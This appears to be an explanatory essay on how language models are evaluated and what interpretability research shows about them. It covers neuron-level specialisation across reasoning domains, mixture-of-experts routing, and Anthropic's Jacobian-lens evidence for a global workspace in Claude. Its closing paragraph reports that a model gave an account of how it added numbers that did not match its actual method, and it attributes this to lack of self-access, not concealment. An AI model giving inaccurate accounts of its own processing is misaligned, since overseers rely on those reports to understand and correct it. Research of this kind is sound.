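Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a comparison between people and language models whose result changed under fairer conditions. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than models at difficult sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty," where "holds" has to agree with "man" although "cabinets" is closer. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models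 did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had faced.

Millière and Rathkopf call the mistake in the original comparison *auxiliary oversight*. It consists of assuming that a failure always reveals a missing ability, when something else may have got in the way. They distinguish three obstacles:

- *Extra demands.* Small models often assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied", but do worse when asked which sentence is better English. The question requires them to make an explicit judgement as well as to track grammar.
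- *Too little computation.* One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the "____ were too big". After a few rounds of internal processing it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the right answer, "glow sticks".
- *Interference.* A network can learn a general method for addition while remnants of memorised answers still disrupt its output.

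Their second bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. A model that looked up memorised sums would fail on new ones and so would not be competent at addition, but a model with a general procedure would be, even if no person adds that way. By the same reasoning, a system could integrate information without anything like a human workspace, provided its method also worked on new problems. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, in which researchers excuse people's grammatical errors as slips but treat a model's errors as proof of incompetence.

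A fairer test can lower an estimate of a model's reasoning ability as well as raise it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), which Mitchell co-wrote, tested models on puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The models received the colours as numbers. When they produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70 percent of the time, against about 90 percent for people. Some of their rules depended on the numbers, which were arbitrary. When given images instead, the models solved far fewer puzzles, but they sometimes stated the right rule and then failed to produce the right grid. Accuracy therefore overestimated their reasoning with numbers and underestimated it with images. These were early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, and later ones are much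 stronger, but a higher score still wouldn't show which rule a model had used.

### Could this excuse any failure?

A critic can reply that talk of degrees and kinds makes the comparative view impossible to refute. If a system fails a test, defenders of the view can blame the test's format. If it fails in every format, they can say it has a different kind of integration. Shuker and colleagues make much the same complaint about general intelligence in animals. They think researchers define it only by the correlations that are supposed to prove it exists.

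The reply is that each excuse has to yield a new prediction. Millière and Rathkopf want descriptions of a model's abilities that predict and explain its behaviour as well as possible, and they count an obstacle as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is separate from the ability in question. A dispute about analogy puzzles illustrates this requirement. Some GPT models could solve puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis then scrambled the order of the alphabet. People did about as well as before, while the models did much worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues answered that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did badly without a code interpreter.

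If Webb and colleagues are right, the same models should solve the scrambled puzzles once they have an interpreter to count with, and should fail at similar counting that involves no analogy. If they can count and still fail the puzzles, poor counting doesn't explain the failure.

Claims about integration can take the same form. Suppose someone says that a programming agent shares information widely through its notes but learns nothing lasting in its weights. If so, a lesson it recorded while fixing one project should help it with a different one, and deleting the note should bring the old mistake back. If the lesson helps only with the first project, the agent shares information less widely than described.

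## Do specialised parts form inside a single trained model?

Damage to the brain's language areas can leave a person unable to speak or follow sentences but still able to do arithmetic, reason and work out what other people believe. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) summarises this evidence and brain scans that support it. The language network, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds strongly to sentences but hardly at all to sums or music. The multiple demand network responds to difficult problems of many kinds, including mathematics, logic and computer code, and the theory of mind network responds when people think about beliefs and intentions. Neuroscientists have also found areas that respond when people reason about physical objects. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and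 Pezzelle, 2025) mentions critics who think the case for a language network relies too heavily on scans, and others who doubt that the form of language can be separated from its use.

Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues applied this distinction to AI in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023; journal version 2024). They separated formal competence, which is getting words and grammar right, from functional competence, which is using language to reason, recall facts or understand people. Models at the time wrote fluently but reasoned badly. One remedy the paper proposed was to make the two abilities as distinct in models as they are in the brain, either by design or by letting the separation emerge in training. Models now reason much better, so researchers can check whether that separation has emerged.

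### Finding the neurons behind 46 tasks

The broadest search so far is by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, on 46 short tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Every problem came in two versions that differed in one detail that changed the right answer. For example, "The keys on the table" needs "are", while "The key on the table" needs "is". The researchers kept only pairs in which the model got both versions right.

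They wanted to know which neurons each task depends on. A neuron here is one unit in a layer's feed-forward network. A direct test would be to run the model on the "keys" sentence but give one neuron the value it has for the "key" sentence. If that made the model more likely to choose "is", the neuron would matter for the task. But these models have 1.3 to 2.5 million neurons, so testing them one by one would take too long.

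*Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together. The researcher runs the model on both versions and records every neuron's activation, z. The next step is to measure L, the model's preference for "are" over "is", and calculate how much L would change if each neuron's activation rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient, and one backward pass through the network gives it for every neuron. The score for neuron i is then

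scoreᵢ = (zᵢ original − zᵢ alternative) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each extra unit of activation raises L by 0.4. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron scores zero if it responds equally to both nouns or has no effect on the verb. The estimate assumes that the gradient (here 0.4) is constant, which is only approximately true, so the results need checking by intervention.

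Han and colleagues took these measurements at the last token before the answer, added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task, and kept the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest totals. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either list. The average overlap was 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. In a model with two million neurons, each list would have 2,000, and two lists would share about 460 neurons within a domain and about 120 across domains. Two random lists of that size would share about two. Tasks in different domains share far more than chance would produce, but even tasks in the same domain rely mostly on different neurons.

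To check that these neurons matter, Han and colleagues ablated the ones listed for one task while the model did another. They gave the neurons the values they would have had on the other version of the problem, rather than switching them off. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

| Domain | Tasks | Example of a matched pair | Overlap within / across domains | Points lost within / across domains |
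|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses" (stand) / "The actress" (stands) | 9.9% / 1.0% | 20.4 / 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 / 130 − 129 | 14.2% / 3.1% | 32.0 / 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Light on charcoal (absorbs) / on a steel blade (reflects) | 12.7% / 4.7% | 16.0 / 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali lauded Wei (proud) / Ali shamed Wei (ashamed) | 8.6% / 3.0% | 7.9 / 2.0 |

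Language is the most clearly separate part. The evidence for a separate social part is the weakest, because the difference in points lost was not statistically significant. Han and colleagues asked a Qwen model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they ablated its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. It wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions when they ablated its physical reasoning neurons instead.

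### How far to trust the four domains

Tasks in the same domain often share vocabulary, which could make their neurons overlap even if the reasoning had nothing in common. Han and colleagues tested this by sorting the tasks into four groups, first by neuron overlap and then by similarity of wording. They scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, with 1 being a perfect match and 0 being chance. Neuron overlap scored 0.78, and the best measure of wording scored 0.39. Wording therefore accounts for some of the pattern but probably not all of it.

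Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which does well on the language tasks and fails nearly all the others. It showed a division between language and everything else, but not between the three kinds of reasoning. They conclude that the finer divisions depend on being able to do the tasks. This is plausible, but GPT-2 usually favoured the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so the method had little to trace. The comparison therefore can't rule out that the format of the tasks contributes to the overlap in larger models. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same layout, with two solved examples before the question, and neurons that help turn a judgement into an answer in that layout could look like neurons for physical reasoning.

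The size of the separation also depends on how many neurons count as important. With the top 5 percent instead of the top 0.1 percent, overlap was 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent across them. Larger sets are bound to overlap more, but the ablations also showed less separation. In one Qwen model, ablating the top 5 percent lowered performance by 43 points within a domain and almost 17 points across domains. The most influential neurons are fairly specialised, but a model also relies on many others that contribute to several kinds of task.

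The 25.9-point drop also comes partly from setting the neurons to misleading values. When Han and colleagues used the neurons' average values instead, ablation in the same Qwen model lowered scores by 8.0 points within formal reasoning and only 1.8 within physical reasoning. The losses were still larger within domains than across them. The pattern is more convincing than the size of the effect, since a model that loses only about two points without its most important "physical" neurons must be able to do most physical reasoning by other means.

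### Why earlier searches found less

AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a simpler method, called a localizer, from brain imaging. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, selected the 1 percent of units whose response to the sentences most exceeded their response to the non-words, and set those units to zero. Language broke down in all ten models they tested this way. One Mistral model then continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when they removed random units instead. They also looked for reasoning units by comparing responses to hard and easy sums, and for social units by comparing responses to stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. They found evidence of reasoning units in only three of ten models, and of social units in four.

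A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), had weaker results. It tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with up to 90 billion parameters. Ablating the selected units did no more damage than ablating random ones, and on a mathematics test, ablating the least active units did more damage than ablating the selected ones. Ablating units selected with sums even affected social tasks more than ablating units selected with social stories.

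These results are stronger evidence against the localizer than against specialisation. A localizer selects units by how differently they respond, without checking whether they influence the answer. Hanna and colleagues add that some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that even small errors in their values can ruin a model's output. A localizer will tend to select such neurons, so setting them to zero may wreck a model's language even if they are not specialised for it. Attribution patching avoids much of this problem because it accounts for influence, and Han and colleagues replaced activations with values the model actually produces.

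Researchers also disagree about what "language" covers. AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that a model without its language units can't do any task given in words, because it can't understand the question. But Han and colleagues found that ablating language neurons lowered scores in the other domains by less than half a point. The two groups probably ablated different things. Han and colleagues' language tasks mostly require choosing the right word form, so the neurons they found may do little to help the model understand questions in other domains. The comparison with brain damage is loose, because a person with damaged language areas can still do a sum on paper, whereas a language model receives almost everything as text.

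An ablation can show that part of a model is necessary for a task. Hanna and colleagues used a stronger test, which also required the part to be sufficient. They looked for *circuits*, the smallest parts of a model that can do a task when everything outside them carries activity from the wrong version of the problem. They found circuits for five formal and five functional tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and required each circuit to recover at least 85 percent of the model's performance.

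The formal circuits had little in common. Their median overlap was 15 percent, against 11 percent between formal and functional circuits, which doesn't suggest a single network for language. Closely related tasks may share more, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports this for several kinds of grammatical agreement. Hanna and colleagues also tested whether one task's circuit could do another task, which they measured as

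F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the whole model's score on the second task, m_C is its score when only the first task's circuit works normally, and m_∅ is its score when no part of it does. An F of 1 would mean that the circuit does the second task as well as the whole model. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between a formal task and a functional one, depending on which kind of task the circuit came from. This is some evidence of two families of mechanisms, although no circuit performed well on another circuit's task.

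Every circuit also included all the model's feed-forward networks, from the first layer to the last. At that scale the whole model looks like one shared system, whereas Han and colleagues found differences between neurons inside the same networks. Even finer tools produce more parts. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped the internal features of a two-billion-parameter model by when they became active. They chose 270 groups after comparing maps with 10 to 300. One group responded to contradictions between two statements. Suppressing the groups most closely linked to an ability harmed it more than suppressing unrelated ones did. No particular number of parts, whether 4 or 270, has therefore been established for these models.

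### Whether experts specialise by subject

Unlike the models that Han and colleagues studied, mixture-of-experts models have built-in divisions of this kind. A router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. In 2024, researchers examined Mixtral, a model of this type, and found that the subject of a text, such as physics or law, made little difference to which experts its tokens reached. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeated the analysis on a newer model. For each expert, it compared the share of its tokens that came from one kind of text with that text's share of the whole collection. If legal text made up 5 percent of the collection, for example, a legal specialist should receive much more than 5 percent of its tokens from legal text. Most experts showed no such preference.

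*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that handle tokens whatever the subject. But experts may specialise by task rather than by broad subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that they do precise jobs, such as processing word endings in early layers and enforcing formats in late ones. One expert in the OLMoE model deals with patent and legal citations, a specialism that a count of tokens by subject could easily miss. Experts may also divide by language. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) distinguishes experts that one language dominates from those that several languages share.

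An expert can also contain several specialisms. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found individual neurons that were exclusive to one domain inside experts that served several. Some experts held more than their share of a domain's neurons, so the boundaries between experts are somewhat related to subject. But they are a poor guide to how a model divides its work, and Kimi K3's 896 experts shouldn't be treated as 896 mental faculties.

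Developers can also build the brain's divisions into a model. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) copied every layer of a small trained model four times to make experts for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They trained first the experts and then the router on about 3,000 worked answers, in which another model had labelled each sentence with the expert that should handle it. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 examples without such labels.

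The division largely survived the last stage. Removing the logic expert badly damaged the model's mathematics, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. Removing the language expert hurt performance on every test. The model did as well as or better than comparable models without the imposed divisions, so brain-like parts need not make a model worse, at least at one to three billion parameters. But the labels supplied the divisions, so the experiment is not evidence that they would have formed without help.

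### Specialised parts that are still open to one another

A set of neurons that matters mainly for physical reasoning is specialised, and it might count as a module by the loose definition Carruthers used in defending massive modularity. It is a module in Fodor's sense only if it can't use other information. The logic expert in the brain-inspired model is specialised but doesn't meet Fodor's condition. It handles certain tokens, but in doing so it can draw on all the earlier tokens, including those that went to the social expert. The neurons of an ordinary transformer can also use other information, since they take their input from the residual stream.

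Testing for encapsulation requires problems where one kind of knowledge changes the answer to another kind of question. Suppose Ravi's sister, who loves practical jokes, hands him a large rock and tries not to laugh when he throws it into the pool. A part that used only information about rocks and water would predict that the rock sinks. Someone who also considered the sister's behaviour might guess that it was made of foam and would float. None of the 46 tasks has this form, so we can't tell from the low overlap between domains whether the model could use such a clue.

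Han and colleagues discuss a richer example. To predict a word near the end of a detective novel, a model might have to narrow down the suspects, understand their motives and work out whether a bullet could have come through a certain window. Han and colleagues tested these abilities separately, mostly with a sentence or two of text and a short answer. They also examined only feed-forward neurons, leaving out attention, an obvious place to look for cooperation. Two circuits with no neurons in common could still use the same representations. They point out that researchers could trace how a model's language system supplies its reasoning systems, since every connection can be measured, but their study didn't attempt this.

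### Is modularity a general principle of intelligence?

Han and colleagues conclude more broadly that modularity may be a general principle of how intelligent systems tend to be organised. They draw an analogy with convergent evolution. Bats and whales developed echolocation separately, which suggests that it is a good solution to a problem they shared. If brains and language models also separately developed the same divisions, those divisions may be a good solution to the problem of thinking about many subjects.

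The comparison weakens one explanation of why brains are modular. Neurons use a lot of energy, so a brain might save energy by activating only a few for each task. Training doesn't penalise a language model for using more neurons, but some specialisation still appears. Han and colleagues suggest interference as the reason. A system that has to follow a sentence, a person's motive and a bullet's path at the same time could confuse them if the same neurons represented all three, and learning about one could overwrite what it knew about another. Nobody has yet shown that this is why the models developed specialised neurons.

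The weak point is the word "separately". Bats and whales evolved echolocation independently, but language models learn from text written by people, whose brains already have these divisions. People put proofs in mathematics books and motives in novels, so a model trained to predict such text could pick up the divisions from the way people write, even if other divisions would have worked just as well. The choice of tasks also favours the human divisions. Han and colleagues chose tasks to represent four brain networks, although nobody has tested many of these tasks on people in a brain scanner, and then checked whether the model's neurons would fall into four groups.

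Specialisation also appears in networks that were never trained on human text, so human text can't be the whole explanation. Han and colleagues cite small networks that developed separate groups of neurons for several simple tasks, and image networks that split into two parts as they learned to recognise both faces and objects. These cases support the idea that networks trained on many different tasks tend to dedicate some neurons to each. They don't show that every intelligent system would separate social from physical reasoning. A better test would train networks in a simulated world, without human text, on problems that involve both objects and other agents. If the same division appeared there, it would be much harder to attribute it to human writing.

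## Does a trained model have a shared workspace?

Han and colleagues left open how a model's specialised neurons exchange information. A global workspace would be one way. Chalmers noted in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) that a number of people have said standard language models don't seem to have one. Engineers don't build a global workspace into a transformer, but training might produce one.

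In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported evidence of a shared workspace in the company's own Claude models (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in striking results about its products, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude's weights. But the researchers released code for their method, so others can try it on models with public weights.

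### A lens for words the model could say

People can usually describe a thought they are aware of, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that a model can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change inside the model affects the words it produces, immediately or later in the text.

Take the vector for token t after layer ℓ, written h_ℓ,t. If a researcher changes it slightly, the final-layer vectors for that token and all later ones change too. A grid of numbers called a Jacobian matrix records these rates of change. The Jacobian for one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever the concept happens to be doing in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

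J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over t, all t′ ≥ t, and prompts

They could then take any vector from layer ℓ and convert it into scores for words:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" rescales the vector, and W_U is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to say, on average across contexts. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it came from the end. This works fairly well in late layers but produces mostly meaningless fragments in earlier ones.

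The lens also gives each token its own direction at each layer. The direction for "spider" is the one in which a small push most increases the model's tendency to say "spider". There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so combining enough of these directions could probably reproduce any state of the model. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the states that can be made by adding positive amounts of only a few directions, usually no more than 25. Any vector then has a part inside the J-space and a remainder outside it.

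Most of their experiments use a swap. To replace "spider" with "ant", they measure how much of each word's direction a vector contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest unchanged.

### Report, control, reasoning and reuse

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the answer, and when they swapped it for "Rugby", the model said rugby. An effect like this was almost guaranteed, because the lens is built from effects on words. In a more informative experiment, they split the model's full representation of a concept into its J-space part, which held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the remainder. With both parts scaled to the same strength, swapping the J-space part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainder.

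The model can also change what is in the J-space when told to. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", "orange" appeared in the lens. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". Neither instruction affected the copied sentence. Like people told not to think of a white bear, the model had difficulty ignoring a concept when told to. The concept appeared less often than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned.

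The experiments on reasoning are harder to explain as a by-product of the method. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the matching answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

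Swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider", typically took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the answer, such as "8". If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate steps also appeared in order when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7: the lens's top-ranked number was 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

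A workspace should also let many processes use the same information. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" while the model answered different questions about France. Its answers changed to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that the swap would have changed at most one answer if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

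In a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words, so the evidence for reuse is much stronger for some kinds of concept than for others. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may not find the representation the model uses for them.

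### Swapping Spanish for French

The theory also predicts that well-practised skills can run without the workspace. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks on Spanish passages that never named their language. For each task, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
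| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after the researchers inserted a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers about the language followed the swap on almost every trial, but the swap had little effect on the last two tasks. The model therefore seems to represent the passage's language in at least two ways, one that it uses to write Spanish and another that it uses to name the language or reason about it. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so finding a concept in the J-space doesn't show that the model is using it for the task.

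A test with line lengths produced a similar division. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text and break its lines at roughly the right column, which requires some record of each line's length in characters. No numbers appeared in the lens during this task, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with blindsight, in which people with damage to part of their visual field can guess where an object is while reporting that they saw nothing.

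### What the model can do without it

The researchers also removed the J-space's main contents by deleting the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, over a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, because deleting those could have spoiled an answer without affecting the reasoning behind it.

Under the heaviest version of this ablation, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model did about as well as before at judging sentiment, recognising acceptable grammar, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. But its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

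On mathematical word problems, ablation hurt performance much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Written text can evidently perform some of the workspace's functions, much as inner speech does in Carruthers's account of human thought.

It is less clear what separates the tasks that survived from those that didn't. Translation suffered badly, but continuing a Spanish passage did not depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict whether a new task will need it. They suggest that a task could count as automatic for a language model if it doesn't depend on the J-space, but that would make it true by definition that automatic tasks bypass the workspace. The Spanish and line-length experiments are better evidence for the theory, because the difference between using information and reporting it was clear in advance.

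### Where it is and how much it holds

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space behaves like a workspace from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. In this range, the same concepts often stay near the top of the lens's list across several tokens. The lens gives mostly noise in earlier layers, and in later layers it mainly gives the word the model is about to produce.

The J-space accounts for less than 10 percent of the variance in the model's activity at any layer. Much of the rest concerns grammar and other routine matters. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that directions chosen by this kind of averaging can explain any share of the variance, so the method doesn't guarantee such a low figure.

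About 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once, but they represent fewer separate ideas, because several directions can express the same one. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were present in the J-space at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly all 80 animal words on the list appeared in the J-space within the first few items, including animals it hadn't reached yet. It was apparently representing the category instead of remembering every entry. Once the list switched to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals.

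The connections inside the model also favour the J-space. In the middle layers, feed-forward networks amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Gurnee and colleagues also identified the 1 percent of attention heads in these layers that best copy J-space contents from one token to another. To test these heads, they inserted concepts such as "lightning" while the model was reading a question, and asked what thought it had detected. Switching off the heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 percent. But it changed the model's most likely next word at only 5 percent of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2 percent for random heads.

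### How it differs from the brain's workspace

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found everything the theory describes in the brain. A transformer has no clearly separate processors for different kinds of input. It also has no recurrent loops within a single pass, so later layers can use what earlier ones produced but can't send anything back to them. A model can partly compensate by using many layers and by writing words that become input for its next pass.

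The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may have no direction for "sheepdog". It also lists concepts without showing how they are related, so "dog", "man" and "bite" could appear together whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. Nobody yet knows what determines which information enters the J-space.

Anthropic invited three responses and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is by Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, a neurologist who helped develop the brain version of the theory. They see a close functional parallel with the brain, especially in how the same information can be unavailable for report during a routine task but become available when a question requires it.

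They also stress differences between Claude and the brain. Recurrent loops sustain activity in the brain's workspace even without new input, whereas Claude processes information only in response to input. Claude also has no lasting episodic memory, because a conversation doesn't change its weights.

Ignition is the sudden change in the brain when one pattern of activity takes over the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache were initially unconvinced that anything like it occurred in the model. Gurnee and colleagues later added an experiment that blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the model's activity shifted gradually as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it settled on one country or the other, switching sharply between them. This resembles ignition, but keeping one concept active only moderately impaired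 the model's arithmetic, so it isn't clear that concepts compete for space in the model as strongly as in people.

A test based on one of their suggestions provides better evidence of control. The model read about a trip involving croissants and the Louvre, and was told to name either the country the trip implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected how well the model named France. But when it was told to name a different country, the removal made it fail roughly five times as often. The model apparently needed the early representation to suppress the obvious answer.

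### A set, a stream or a workspace

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long wrote another of the responses. Butlin and colleagues point out that "global workspace" could refer to any of three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- *Privileged set.* Some of the model's representations are available for report, deliberate control and flexible reasoning.
- *Privileged stream.* These representations also form a unit. They might share a limited space, for example, and influence which others enter it.
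- *Full workspace.* The stream also connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them.

A model could have a set of ideas that affect what it says without those ideas forming a single stream. For example, ideas useful for arithmetic and ideas useful for fiction might both affect what the model says, but through separate mechanisms and with little influence on each other. The lens could detect both kinds, and a researcher might mistake them for the contents of one shared workspace.

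Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence only for the privileged set. They see signs of a stream, including the limited capacity, the sequences of intermediate results and the attention heads that carry J-space contents. But the lens may miss many concepts, which makes its estimate of capacity unreliable. The attention-head results are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space.

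They also raise a problem with the evidence for broadcast. The lens selects directions that affect what the model says later, so it will tend to find directions that have large effects inside the model. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* supports this concern by showing that the lens tends to select directions whose effects are strong and consistent across contexts. This selection might explain part of the finding that J-lens directions are unusually influential, but it can't easily explain why "China" produced Beijing, Chinese and Asia in answer to different questions.

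A full workspace is the least certain of the three. Butlin, Long and colleagues set four conditions for one in 2023. Two of them, modules and global broadcast, are especially hard to apply to a transformer, because it may consist of many overlapping circuits with no clear boundaries.

The difference between a set and a stream matters most for integration. With only a set, many parts of the model could use a concept without combining their results. The list experiment suggests something more unified, since colours displaced animals. But the colours were also new words in the input, which could have changed the J-space regardless of what it already contained. A more direct test would insert one concept into the J-space, keep the text the same, and see whether this changed which other concepts entered next.

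### Trying the lens on other models

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the third response. Nanda is convinced that models have an internal working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives a rough view of it, but takes no strong position on whether this memory is a global workspace. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also tested the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. They built the lens using only 25 short prompts.

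| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Controlling the J-space on instruction | Moderate success |
| Intermediate concepts in tasks across languages | Replicated, both in reading the concepts and in swapping them |
| Division into early, middle and late layers | Similar, but less distinct |
| Intermediate concepts in two-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
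| Planned rhymes and multi-step arithmetic | Not replicated |

The result for factual questions is important because it allows a simpler explanation than two-step reasoning. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could identify France and then recall its capital. Or it could reach Paris without an intermediate step, by combining a general association with France and a separate signal that the answer is a capital city. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, which counts against the second explanation. Tests on Qwen found no such evidence, though Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy to require real two-step reasoning.

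The rhyming and arithmetic tests may have failed because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model. Even so, the evidence that models use the J-space for silent multi-step reasoning comes mostly from Claude. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes another unsuccessful attempt, on a much older and smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether small models have a workspace at all.

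Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase, such as one meaning "what does it mean". Unexpectedly, these tokens appeared in the lens when a sentence was ambiguous, as in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". Qwen normally recognised the pun, but when the researchers suppressed the directions for these tokens, it was more likely to take the sentence literally and discuss the nutritional value of eggs. This preliminary finding suggests that a model can represent what it is trying to work out as well as the facts involved. English-language models might do the same without the lens detecting it, if their vocabularies have no single token for the idea.

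A later analysis, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), found that most of the lens's signal comes from effects over short distances in the text and from a sparse set of concepts. The lens may therefore be better at finding ideas that will soon affect the output than plans that matter much later.

Other researchers are deliberately adding workspaces to models. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai for a shared space that would translate information between separately trained vision and language networks. It also mentions the Global Key-Value Workspace, which researchers built into pretrained language models in 2026. The modules in a system like VanRullen and Kanai's would be easy to identify, but researchers would still need a separate test to tell whether the modules combined what they received with their own knowledge or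 merely relayed it.

### When a model's explanation doesn't match its method

If people report what is in their workspace, they should have trouble describing processes outside it. Experiments often show this, as when a split-brain patient gave a false reason for choosing a shovel.

Language models can make the same kind of mistake. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers compared how a model added numbers with how it said it had added them, and found that the explanation had little to do with the method. The model's training text contains many descriptions of how people add, so it can give one without access to its own calculation, and it may not have been hiding anything.

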